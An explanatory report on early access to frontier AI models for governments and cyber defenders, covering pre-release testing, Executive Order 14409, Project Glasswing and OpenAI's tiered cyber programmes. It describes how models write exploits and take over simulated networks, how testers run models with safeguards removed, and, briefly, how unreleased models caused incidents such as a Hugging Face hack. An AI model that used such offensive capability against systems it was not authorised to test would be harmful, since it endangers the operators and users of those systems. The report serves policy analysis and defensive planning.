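# Early access to frontier AI models for governments and cyber defenders: can it offset the labs' lead?

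## What gap is early access meant to close?

Early access lets selected outsiders test or use an artificial intelligence (AI) model before the public can. Companies that build frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time, have given early access to government testing bodies and to security teams they have vetted. Most early access so far concerns cybersecurity, where the aim is to let defenders prepare before attackers have the same tools.

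Early access exists because AI labs do not release everything they build. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, November 2026) cites more than two dozen anonymous sources in reporting that Anthropic and OpenAI hold models far more powerful than those they have released. Part of what the sources describe is visible from outside the labs. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been unsolved for more than 150 years.

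A lead of this kind casts doubt on the common hope that many advanced AI systems in many hands will keep one another in check, because any person or AI system that does harm will run into others able to notice and respond. A narrower version holds that attackers equipped with AI will face defenders equipped with AI. Both versions assume rough parity. If one party's model finds flaws that no one else's can, adding more of the weaker models may not help.

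### Two gaps

Discussions of early access tend to conflate two gaps. The first is between defenders and outside attackers, such as a hospital's security team and a ransomware gang. It depends on which side first gets a model that can find and exploit a certain kind of flaw, and on how long the other side takes to catch up. The second is between a lab and everyone outside it, including the hospital, the gang and most of the government. Its size is how far the lab's best internal model is ahead of anything outsiders can use or inspect.

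A lab that keeps a model to itself keeps it from attackers, but also extends its own lead over everyone else. Releasing the model to everyone shrinks that lead, but gives attackers the model on the same day as defenders. Early access is a compromise that gives the model to chosen defenders and not to attackers. It reduces the lab's lead only over that group and only for that model, and by then the lab may already be using a stronger one.

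The gap between a lab and the rest of the world matters even if nobody at the lab means harm. According to Mills, unreleased models caused some of the industry's most shocking safety incidents, including a hack of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on how AI companies use their own systems internally, calls this use a key source of both benefits and risks, and reports that it appears to be ungoverned.

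### The life of a software flaw

A receptionist at a dental practice might keep the appointment book open in Firefox, Mozilla's web browser. If the part of Firefox that runs the code in web pages contains a mistake, an attacker could write a page that uses it to run their own program on the receptionist's laptop. Such a mistake is called a vulnerability, and the code that takes advantage of it is called an exploit.

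Suppose a security researcher finds the mistake first and reports it privately to Mozilla. The researcher will publish the details only after a set time, usually 90 days. This practice, called coordinated disclosure, gives the software maker time to act and a reason not to delay. Mozilla's engineers write a patch, an update that removes the flaw, and add it to Firefox's source code, which anyone can read. Users get the patch in the next release. Firefox downloads that release automatically, but the laptop stays exposed until the receptionist restarts the browser.

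The wait between a public fix and the release that contains it can be long. In *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits*, Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) found a median wait of 19 days for 18 Firefox patches from early 2026. They call this fast by industry standards, since companies typically take many weeks or months to deal with flaws in business software.

Meanwhile an attacker has two routes to the same laptop. One is to find the flaw independently and use it before a patch exists, which makes it a zero-day. *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026) counts only flaws that attackers exploited before a patch was public, and tracked 90 in 2025. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) uses the term for any previously undiscovered flaw. The two kinds of figure are not comparable, because the thousands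 of zero-days that Anthropic reported its restricted model Claude Mythos Preview had found were discoveries, not attacks.

The other route starts from the patch. An attacker compares the old code with the new to work out what the flaw was. Every machine that has not yet installed the update is then a possible target. Specialists call a flaw at this stage an N-day, and they call the time between the public fix and its installation the patch gap.

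Scarce experts used to need weeks to work back from a patch to an exploit, which gave everyone else time to update. The WannaCry attack of 2017 came 59 days after the patch for the flaw it used. In the Firefox tests by Xiao and colleagues, Mythos Preview wrote its first working exploit in just under an hour and eight in roughly 12 hours. These tests used the browser's script engine on its own, and a real attacker would still have to find targets, deliver the exploit and avoid detection. Even so, 19 days is a long time for the dental practice to wait.

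Disclosure rules are changing in response. *Policy and Disclosure* (Silvanovich, 2026), from Google's Project Zero team, which looks for flaws in widely used software, says it is now reasonable, though imperfect, to assume no delay between patch and exploit. AI has also raised the risk that several parties, some of them malicious, will find the same flaw. Project Zero's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* currently gives software makers 90 days to fix a flaw, and the team plans to cut this to 60 days in February 2027 and 30 in January 2028. The limit is seven days if attackers are already using the flaw.

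*Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (Anthropic, 2026) shortens the company's disclosure deadline from 90 days to 30 for high- and critical-severity flaws and to 45 for the rest. The new deadlines apply from 2027, according to *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* (Zorz, 2026). A short deadline gives attackers less time to find a flaw while it is still secret. It is also harder on users whose suppliers are slow to release patches, because Project Zero publishes the details on the due date whether or not a patch exists.

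### Why one model serves both sides

Engineers who want to repair a software flaw and attackers who want to exploit it must both first find it, understand what triggers it and confirm that it is real. Carlini and colleagues state that Anthropic did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to attack software. The ability emerged from general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy, which also made the model better at writing patches.

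The ability of Anthropic's models to exploit software flaws rose abruptly. The earlier model Opus 4.6 turned flaws it had found in Firefox into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. When the researchers repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, it did so 181 times.

A lab therefore cannot easily release a model's defensive abilities while withholding its offensive ones. It can use training, filters and monitoring as safeguards to stop the model from helping with harmful requests. But a criminal and a tester who needs to show a manager that a flaw is serious can ask for a working exploit in identical words.

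Defenders do not need the best model for everything. In *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, Lohn (2025) observes that a superior model may bring no benefit on a task simple enough for an inferior one, and that a cheap or fast model can prevail where volume or speed decides the outcome. On difficult tasks, the differences between models are large. Xiao and colleagues gave several models 21 patches for the core of Microsoft Windows. Opus 4.8, a publicly available model that they ran with its safeguards off, used 15 of the patched flaws to crash the test machine but never gained full control of it. Mythos Preview crashed it through 18 and gained full control through eight, at an average cost of about $2,000 each.

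A company that checked its exposure with Opus 4.8 alone might have decided that none of these patches was urgent. Microsoft's ratings, which are based on what human attackers can do, would have supported that decision for many of them. Microsoft had rated 14 of the 21 flaws as less likely or unlikely to be exploited, but Mythos Preview used 13 of those 14 to crash the machine.

It is unclear whether AI favours attackers or defenders overall. Lohn collected nine arguments for an advantage on each side and concluded that the field has too many facets for a single answer. Carlini and colleagues expect defenders to gain in the long run. They compare AI models to fuzzers, programs that feed software random input until something breaks. Fuzzers also raised fears of helping attackers, but are now a standard defensive tool. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because a fuzzer finds crashes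 but doesn't write exploits. Carlini and colleagues also warn that attackers could have the advantage in the short term if labs release models carelessly. Anthropic designed Project Glasswing, its early-access programme for selected companies and open-source developers, for this period.

### From staged release to differential access

The practice of giving a model to some people before others began well before AI could write exploits. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) presented GPT-2, a text generator, but the company withheld the full version for fear that people would use it to produce deceptive or abusive text at scale. It published a much smaller version first and larger ones over the following nine months, which it called staged release. In May 2019 it also gave the two largest versions to partners in the AI and security communities, months before the public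 got them. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a broad survey of large AI models, describes the purpose as buying time to test for bias, prepare for misuse and let society adapt.

Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2*, recorded a largely negative reaction to the model's delayed release among academic language researchers, some of whom saw it as a bid for media attention. OpenAI acknowledged that others could reproduce the model, so the delay could only be temporary. A leak can also end a delay. In 2022 Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service, and the model's weights, the numbers that make it work, leaked 12 days later, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023).

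In *Structured Access*, Shevlane (2022) proposed a more durable form of control. The developer keeps the model on its own servers, and users send requests to it instead of holding a copy. Some controls govern who may use the model and for what, and others prevent users from modifying or reproducing it to get round those limits. The developer can vet applicants, offer different tiers of access, monitor for abuse and revoke access, but it can't do any of this once users have their own copies.

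Shevlane also addresses the objection that structured access concentrates power in the developer's hands, and proposes that developers make their decisions within a wider framework of rules set by governments or independent bodies. Shevlane argues that open release would not solve the problem either, because it leaves each user free to use the technology but gives them no say over how others use it. This is a fair reply, but it works only where such a framework exists.

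The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, introduced the term "differential access" in 2025. Its *Asymmetry by Design* uses the term to mean shaping who can use AI cyber capabilities so that defenders gain more than attackers. Earlier schemes were mostly about whom to keep out. IAPS also considered which defenders should get more access, and set out three approaches in order of rising risk.

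| Approach | Suited to | Who gets access | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promote Access | Lower-risk capabilities | Everyone, with active encouragement for important defenders | Little oversight, so attackers benefit too |
| Manage Access | Medium-risk capabilities | Vetted users in tiers, with fewer restrictions for the most trusted | Complex to run, and may favour organisations with more resources |
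| Deny by Default | The highest-risk capabilities | A select few defenders under close monitoring | Most defenders go without, and are unprepared if an adversary builds or steals a similar model |

Even Deny by Default normally gives some defenders access, though its most extreme form would limit access to the developer and governments. IAPS gave several examples of capabilities dangerous enough to justify this approach, including a system that finds and exploits flaws so fast that the existing disclosure process becomes obsolete. In November 2026, Silvanovich called the disclosure timeline that Project Zero had followed since 2021 "clearly insufficient" and gave AI as the reason.

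### Five conditions for a counterweight

An early-access programme can be useful to its members and still do little to offset the labs' lead. To offset that lead, it has to meet five conditions.

1. It comes before attackers have the capability. Defenders need a head start, a period in which they can use a model to find and repair flaws while attackers have nothing comparable.

2. It turns into protection. A flaw that a model has found remains dangerous until someone has checked the report, written the patch and installed it. In an article for Lawfare, the researchers who coined "differential access" distinguish between access to a model and the defensive capacity that an organisation builds from it.

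3. It reaches enough defenders. A browser maker with early access can protect millions of people who have never heard of the programme. Water utilities, schools and hospitals also run systems of their own, often with few security staff, and somebody has to look after those.

4. The lab or a government cannot withdraw it at will. The power to cut off a user is a safety feature in Shevlane's scheme, and it also makes every user dependent on whoever holds that power. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* raised an early version of this worry, that outside auditors might fear losing access if they published unflattering results. It suggested that a neutral board decide who gets in.

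5. It covers the strongest models that exist. A security team could be well ahead of criminals and still far behind the lab that supplies its tools. Mills describes a debate within Anthropic, OpenAI and the wider research community about whether to stop releasing future frontier models and reserve them for internal use. In that case early access might be the only way for outsiders to examine them at all.

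## What do governments get to test or use before a release?

Governments get early access to AI models for testing and defensive use. In a test, officials measure what a model can do, mainly to learn how dangerous it would be if misused. In defensive use, government security teams use the model to find flaws in their networks, then repair them. Most formal arrangements of 2026 cover testing.

### How a pre-release test works

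In the United States, a test usually begins with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). CAISI is the industry's main point of contact in government for testing commercial AI, and it relies on voluntary agreements with the labs. OpenAI and Anthropic signed theirs in 2024. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed in May 2026, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. The two older partnerships continue under updated terms, a spokesperson said in Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

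The lab then supplies a version of the model, often with reduced safeguards or none. If an official asks the ordinary version to write an exploit and it refuses, the refusal shows only that the safeguards worked on that request. It doesn't show what the model could do for a criminal who got around the safeguards or a foreign agency that stole the weights. Officials can measure what the model is able to do by testing it with the safeguards off. But this version is more dangerous than the one the public will get, so the testers have to guard it more carefully.

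The agreements allow tests on classified systems, where officials can use secret material without showing it to the lab. Specialists from other agencies can take part through the TRAINS Taskforce (Testing Risks of AI for National Security), which CAISI convenes. Testers look for demonstrable risks in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. NIST's announcement sets no fixed length for a test, and CAISI can keep examining a model after its release.

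By 5 May 2026, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on leading models that were still unreleased, so labs evidently do hand over their models. The total doesn't show how many tests came before a release or how often they led a lab to change a product.

If CAISI finds a problem during testing, it can tell the lab, which can choose to fix it. NIST describes the aim as "voluntary product improvements". Its announcement does not give CAISI the power to delay or block a release.

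The public may never see the test results. CAISI has published some findings, including security weaknesses in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. But Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* cites a 9 June Wall Street Journal report that Trump administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports while agencies carried out a new executive order.

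### What a test can show

In one of the most detailed public examples, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, had early access to Anthropic's Mythos Preview. UK AISI had run the same cyber tests on AI models since 2023, according to the law firm Stephenson Harwood, so it could compare Mythos Preview directly with earlier models.

One of the institute's two kinds of test was the capture-the-flag exercise, in which a model has to break into a small system to find a hidden piece of text. Each exercise tests a particular skill. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that no model could complete the expert-level exercises before April 2025, but that Mythos Preview succeeded at 73% of them.

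A real attack requires many such skills in sequence, across several machines and parts of a network. To test whether models can manage this, UK AISI built a simulated corporate network called "The Last Ones", as The Decoder explains. The attack has 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking full control of it, and the institute estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps, which it did in three of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps per attempt, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6, the next best model.

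With only ten attempts, three successes are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. The average number of steps completed is more informative than the three complete takeovers, because it also includes the model's progress in failed attempts.

The simulated network was also an easy target because it had no active defenders, people who watch for intruders and shut them out. According to a summary on daily.dev, UK AISI cautioned that its results apply to weakly defended systems and that performance against hardened targets remains uncertain. The result is therefore more relevant to the many small organisations with weak defences than to a bank with a round-the-clock security team.

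The findings also became outdated quickly. In mid-May UK AISI reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had completed "The Last Ones" in six of 10 attempts. It was also the first model to complete a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", succeeding in three of 10 attempts, according to *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026). The rise from three successes to six on "The Last Ones" could be chance, but the first completion of "Cooling Tower" is harder to attribute to chance. A pre-release test covers the version that the lab supplied, and the lab may have a better one within weeks.

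### Section 3 of Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), on 2 June. Section 3 gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to set up a new testing process. The NSA handles electronic intelligence, and CISA is a different body from CAISI. The process has four parts.

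1. **A classified benchmark.** The agencies develop secret tests of AI models' advanced cyber capabilities. They also set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model".

2. **Designation by the NSA.** The NSA's director decides whether a model meets the threshold, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the director of CISA and others. A developer can ask for a decision on a model that is still under development.

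3. **Voluntary access.** Developers can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they plan to release it to "other trusted partners". Rules on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk and intellectual property apply.

4. **Joint selection of partners.** Developers work with the government to choose the trusted partners that get early access. The stated purposes are to promote secure innovation and to strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure.

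The 30 days fall before the release to trusted partners, which can come well before the public release. Much of the press coverage misreported this. *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here’s Why You Can’t Use Them*, for example, describes the 30 days as falling before "a broader release". If a lab plans to give a model to vetted security companies on 1 September and to everyone on 1 November, the government could have it from 2 August, three months before the public. The order has no matching rule for a lab that releases its model straight to the public.

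An earlier draft, which Trump declined to sign, allowed 90 days. The shorter period gives testers less time, but it may help defenders outside government. The software makers and hospitals that are due to get a model next have to wait while officials have it to themselves, and they lose part of their head start if attackers are close behind.

The order also moves the decisive judgement away from CAISI, which it doesn't mention. The NSA's director makes the designation, and CAISI's parent body, NIST, has only a consulting role in section 3. Representative Jim Himes, the top Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, had argued in May that the Commerce Department should have a role in AI policy alongside the intelligence agencies, according to Defense One's *‘It would be insane’ for spy agencies to lack early access* (2026). The designation covers only cyber capabilities, so a model with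 worrying biological knowledge but modest hacking skills would not qualify.

### How voluntary is it?

Section 3 of the order rules out any mandatory licence or approval for new models. Just Security, a law and policy journal, argues that the administration could not lawfully have imposed such a requirement anyway, because the order invokes no existing statute that would allow it, and that courts would quickly stop any attempt to require permits without such a statute.

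The government can also influence a release through export controls. Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department imposed controls that led Anthropic to withdraw Mythos 5, the restricted successor to Mythos Preview, and Fable 5, which the Brennan Center (2026) describes as the publicly accessible version of Mythos 5.

The White House then asked OpenAI to limit its upcoming GPT-5.6 to a small number of government-approved partners, according to a source cited in *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release*. The source said both sides considered the model on a par with Mythos. OpenAI agreed, and on 26 June it began a limited preview for partners whose participation it had shared with the government. Its executives said the voluntary framework did not yet exist. Chief executive Sam Altman told staff this was "not our preferred long term model". On 8 July Axios reported that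 the administration had approved a broad launch.

The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, calls this a de facto licensing system and argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the action against Anthropic was an implicit threat to every other lab. It is unclear how much that threat influenced OpenAI. According to a source in Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), OpenAI had been working with the administration on the release since before Anthropic withdrew its models.

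Even so, the legal argument in Just Security gives labs limited protection. A court can strike down a permit requirement, but a request may never reach a court if the company wants to stay on good terms with the government. The same applies to requests about which partners get access. By mid-July, the administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI, according to *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026).

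### What is known of the August framework

The White House announced on 3 August that it had finalised the framework that section 3 called for. It did not disclose the document, the measures it would use or when companies would start, according to *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026). A White House official said the agencies had met their deadline and were discussing next steps, according to *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026). The tests are voluntary and assess offensive cyber capabilities.

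The reviews cover only closed models, which stay under their developers' control, and exclude open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Officials told the leading labs this at a meeting in early August, according to GigaLaw's *White House to Exclude Review of Some AI Models for Security Risks*, which cites people familiar with the meeting.

This limit is awkward because a developer loses control of an open-weight model once users have their own copies, so a test before release is the last chance to act on a bad result. A voluntary American programme would in any case have trouble reaching Chinese developers of open-weight models.

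It's also unclear whether the programme has started. In late August the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said the agency wanted access to "all the models" and was talking to the leading developers. He did not name any of the developers or say whether the NSA had received an unreleased system, according to Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026).

Pressure to publish the framework grew in September. Hale (2026) reported a lawsuit against federal agencies and criticism from Protect Democracy, an advocacy group, in *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*. A week later, CBS News confirmed in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* that the document was still not public. It was still secret on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (Conner,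 2026) listed basic questions that outsiders could not answer, including which models the framework covers, who has been allowed to read it, and whether it prevents labs from sharing models with foreign governments.

### Who tests first?

The question about foreign governments had already caused a dispute with Britain. On 24 September Politico, citing a person familiar with the matter and a senior administration official, reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to UK AISI until US agencies had tested them (Reuters, *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers*, 2026). A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day (Stan, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, 2026). The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director.

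The administration official said the aim was to secure American systems before partners received the models. The official said the United States went first "because they're American companies" and described this as existing policy for every new frontier model. If UK AISI counts as one of the "other trusted partners" in the executive order, the United States would also get access before UK AISI under the order's 30 days.

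Anthropic had already withheld Mythos 5.1, an updated version of Mythos 5, from the British testers. In its announcement, the company limited the model to "a set of U.S. organizations" and promised to widen access with the US government as quickly as possible. British government testers were therefore waiting behind some American organisations as well as the US government.

UK AISI had kept some of its access. *White House tells AI giants to hold models back* (Koopman, 2026) reports that its director, Henry de Zoete, said it had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release and still had strong relationships with all frontier developers. But all these tests depend on the labs' goodwill, and a British institute with ample funding and experienced staff can still miss a model because of a request from Washington.

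The restriction seems to have been short-lived. The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the administration had reversed its decision and that American developers could again share models with UK AISI before release. The Straits Times carried the news in *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Representatives for Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic had not immediately commented. The restored access may not last.

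### Which agencies use the models?

Officials who have tested a model do not necessarily get to use it. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public in July, after a limited preview that the White House had requested. Ordinary federal departments had to wait until August, when the model became available through a version of OpenAI's business service cleared for government work.

The NSA was using Mythos Preview by April, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported, even though the Pentagon had blacklisted Anthropic. The Pentagon and Anthropic were in dispute over the company's restrictions on some military uses of its models. The NSA's British counterparts said they had access to Mythos Preview through UK AISI, so Britain's testing body also gave intelligence staff access to the model.

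By August the NSA was using versions of Mythos on an experimental basis, according to New York Times reporting cited by Defense One. Current and former officials said the agency was testing the defences of US military networks and evaluating how well the model could find weaknesses in networks belonging to China, Russia, North Korea and Iran. Finding those weaknesses could help the NSA break into other countries' systems, and an agency that wants to exploit a flaw has a reason not to report it to the software maker.

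In June Senator Mark Warner, the top Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, made the NSA's work sound much more alarming. He said that the agency's director, General Joshua Rudd, had described how Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours. The Economist later cited the comment, which caused widespread speculation online. Its defence editor then posted that a US official believed Warner had misunderstood Rudd. According to the official, the work was red-teaming, a controlled exercise in which authorised testers attack a network to find its weaknesses. Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026) recounts the episode.

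Both accounts are second-hand, and neither describes the conditions of the exercise. A red team might start with passwords, network maps or an account inside the system, any of which would make breaking in much less impressive. Without those details, the remark is weak evidence of what Mythos could do to a classified network from outside.

The NSA's access was also unreliable. The same official said that the agency's red teams could use Mythos only through Anthropic's Project Glasswing and had since lost that access. Some NSA analysts lost access to Mythos 5 after the June export controls, though others may have kept earlier versions under separate arrangements. The administration later lifted the restrictions that had cut off access.

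A National Security Presidential Memorandum of June 2026 told intelligence and defence agencies to form "deep, proactive partnerships" with industry and to make the most advanced models available to their staff without delay. It also encouraged them to use several suppliers to avoid depending on one company. The memorandum goes beyond section 3 of the executive order, which covers testing and the choice of partners but does not give the agencies models for everyday work.

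To carry out the memorandum, agencies need secure computers to run the models on as well as a lab's consent. In May officials described a planned AI contract for the spy agencies that would bar use of the model on Americans' data, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The White House wanted the contract to be a template for deals with other companies. But those officials' agencies were short of advanced chips, partly because they had not set aside enough money in earlier years for facilities to house them.

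Civilian defenders have a weaker claim to early access. Section 2 of the executive order directs CISA to help federal agencies, state and local authorities, and operators of critical infrastructure obtain cybersecurity tools, which can include covered frontier models "where appropriate". The order lists rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities as examples of possible beneficiaries, but it creates no enforceable right to access. It also calls for a clearinghouse to coordinate the search for vulnerabilities and the distribution of patches.

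### Taking the results on trust

Under the American process, the public has to trust tests that it cannot inspect. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. No outside expert is in a position to catch a mistake. The NSA also has its own uses for a model that is good at hacking, which is another reason for an outside check.

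Agencies share their assessments with developers and researchers only "as appropriate". Most lab employees have no security clearance, so even the engineers who build a model may not know what score would make it a covered frontier model, or why it got the score it did.

Some of this secrecy is justified. A detailed report could show attackers which methods work, and a lab that knew the test questions could train its model to do well or badly on them. Labs would also hesitate to give officials an unreleased model with its safeguards off if the officials could not keep it secret. Critics accept part of this argument. A June letter from Senator Budd's office (2026) asked the White House to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible". It also praised the NSA's expertise and warned that adversaries might steal American technology or tamper with it.

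The case for speed is also strong. UK AISI's first results for Mythos Preview were out of date in about a month, and publicly reviewing every test could take longer. Himes, who wanted the Commerce Department involved, also said it would be "insane" for intelligence agencies not to have early access to models that can hack.

Neither argument requires the government to keep everything secret. UK AISI published success rates, the number of attempts and the main limits of its tests without giving attackers instructions. The White House could publish the text of its framework, or at least the number of models it has designated, without revealing any test questions. Senator Budd's office argues that publishing evaluations also helps other researchers and warns companies away from unsafe models.

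Liu proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, assess the NSA's standards, while federal agencies keep the final decision. Liu accepts that this would add time and cost, but argues that the centres already have the necessary staff, secure facilities and government contracts. The centres do not rely on funding from the labs. However, they would be less independent of the NSA, whose work they would be checking, because they work under contract to the Defense Department, which includes the NSA.

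Liu also wants NIST to publish criteria for trusted partners based on what an organisation does, so that a company could see whether it qualifies. The Center for American Progress gives an extreme example of what could happen without them, in which the administration secretly gives the Republican National Committee early access to a model before an election and refuses it to the Democrats. The article offers no evidence that anything like this has happened. But without published criteria, a water company that the government turns down can't tell whether it failed a security check, ranked too low on a list or lacked the right contacts.

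## How do labs admit private security teams?

Anthropic and OpenAI both run programmes that let private security teams use AI models with fewer restrictions than the public faces. In spring 2026, Anthropic picked a small group of organisations and gave them a model that the public could not use. OpenAI instead invited applications, checked each applicant's identity and purpose, and mostly relaxed the safeguards on models it had already released. By autumn, both labs were taking applications and sorting applicants into tiers.

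Labs may give a vetted team a stronger model than the public has, or the public model with fewer refusals. Only the stronger model gives the team capabilities that the public model lacks. Fewer refusals save defenders time, but attackers can use the same model, limited only by its safeguards.

A hypothetical small software company can illustrate how the two designs work. It makes an online appointment book that dental practices use, and has four people working on security. They want to search the company's code for flaws, write exploits to confirm which flaws are real, and attack their own booking site to test its defences.

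### Anthropic picks the members of Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced Project Glasswing on 7 April. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists twelve launch partners, including Anthropic itself. The others are seven large technology companies (Microsoft, Google, Amazon Web Services, Apple, NVIDIA, Cisco and Broadcom), the security firms CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, the bank JPMorganChase, and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. Google takes part as a user, although it builds its own frontier models. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access to Mythos Preview.

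Members could use the model to search their own systems and open-source software for flaws, and to run penetration tests, which are simulated attacks. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits, or about $2 million each if split equally among the first 50 or so organisations. Once the credits ran out, members would pay $25 per million tokens (words or parts of words) sent to the model and $125 per million it produced. Anthropic expected partners to share what they learned with one another where they could, and promised a public report within 90 days.

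Anthropic chose members of Project Glasswing by how much damage an attack on their code could do. On 2 June it added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, many of them in industries such as power, water and healthcare. Anthropic estimates that a major attack on most of its partners could affect more than 100 million people (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). New members had to meet its security requirements before they got the model.

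The appointment-book company would probably not have been given access. At launch Anthropic invited only open-source maintainers to apply for Mythos Preview, and an attack on a few thousand dental practices would affect far fewer than 100 million people. The company could still have asked, as other organisations did. By June they had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026), and more than 200 companies and governments had it.

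### OpenAI asks defenders to apply

OpenAI launched its Trusted Access for Cyber programme on 5 February. *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that the company decided to check the person as well as the request, because attackers and defenders can ask for the same thing. Teams that needed a more capable or more permissive model could express interest in an invitation-only scheme. OpenAI also set aside $10 million in credits for teams with a record of finding and fixing flaws in open-source software and critical infrastructure.

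In April OpenAI added tiers to its programme, with stricter checks for access to more powerful capabilities. Users in the highest tier got GPT-5.4-Cyber, which had fewer restrictions on sensitive security work, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026). Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers* reported that OpenAI was expanding the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. Those figures are far larger than Glasswing's membership, but they cover every tier, and only the highest included GPT-5.4-Cyber.

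GPT-5.5-Cyber followed in May as a limited preview for defenders of critical infrastructure. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) shows how three levels of access changed the response to the same request, using an example involving a published flaw in React, a widely used toolkit for building websites.

- **Ordinary GPT-5.5** would not write an exploit for the flaw. It offered safer help, such as a program that checks whether a site runs an affected version.
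- **GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access** wrote the exploit, along with a deliberately vulnerable server to try it on. It would not run the exploit against a live website.
- **GPT-5.5-Cyber** wrote a program to attack the live site, and tested it on a local server.

OpenAI had trained GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to refuse less, although the third response looks like the work of a more capable model. OpenAI did not expect this first preview to beat GPT-5.5 on every cyber test. An updated version in June was both more capable and more permissive. According to CyberMaterial, its success rate was 85.6% on CyberGym, which tests whether a model can reproduce known flaws, compared with 81.8% for the preview. OpenAI gave the update to only about 30 partners.

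The appointment-book company could have applied to Trusted Access from the start. Under OpenAI's terms for the GPT-5.5 models, the company might have to describe its business, its security skills and its planned work. OpenAI then decides, and a paid contract does not guarantee access to GPT-5.5-Cyber. Approved users may test only systems they own or have explicit permission to test, and they may not resell their access or build it into a product for customers. The security team could search its own code and write exploits in a laboratory, but it would need GPT-5.5-Cyber to attack the live booking site.

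### Daybreak Blue and Red

On 10 August OpenAI reorganised access into two tiers under Daybreak, its wider cyber-defence programme. Ordinary users of GPT-5.6 Sol, then OpenAI's public flagship, face both external filters on their requests and refusals trained into the model. Daybreak Blue removes the filters but keeps the trained refusals. Daybreak Red provides separate models, trained for security work, that refuse much less.

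OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) measures the difference on a set of advanced requests, such as getting past a login or chaining several exploits.

| Model and access | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ordinary access | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Blue makes almost no difference here because the test consists of requests that the model itself refuses. The figures do not show how much Blue helps with the everyday work it is meant for, such as reviewing code or investigating a break-in. They also measure the model's willingness to help rather than its skill. On OpenAI's tests of skill, GPT-5.6-Cyber was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at turning known flaws into exploits and at finding severe new flaws. But it scored lower on a test that also graded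 written reports, which OpenAI attributes to its shorter reports. On a harder exploit test with a standard limit on the number of steps, the public model did best.

GPT-6 Cyber, announced on 5 November, is more clearly a stronger model. OpenAI says it outperforms GPT-6 Astra, the company's public model, on most cyber tasks even when Astra does not refuse (Johnson, 2026, *OpenAI debuts GPT-6 Cyber, touting better performance — and safety guardrails*). A limited number of Daybreak Red customers get it first.

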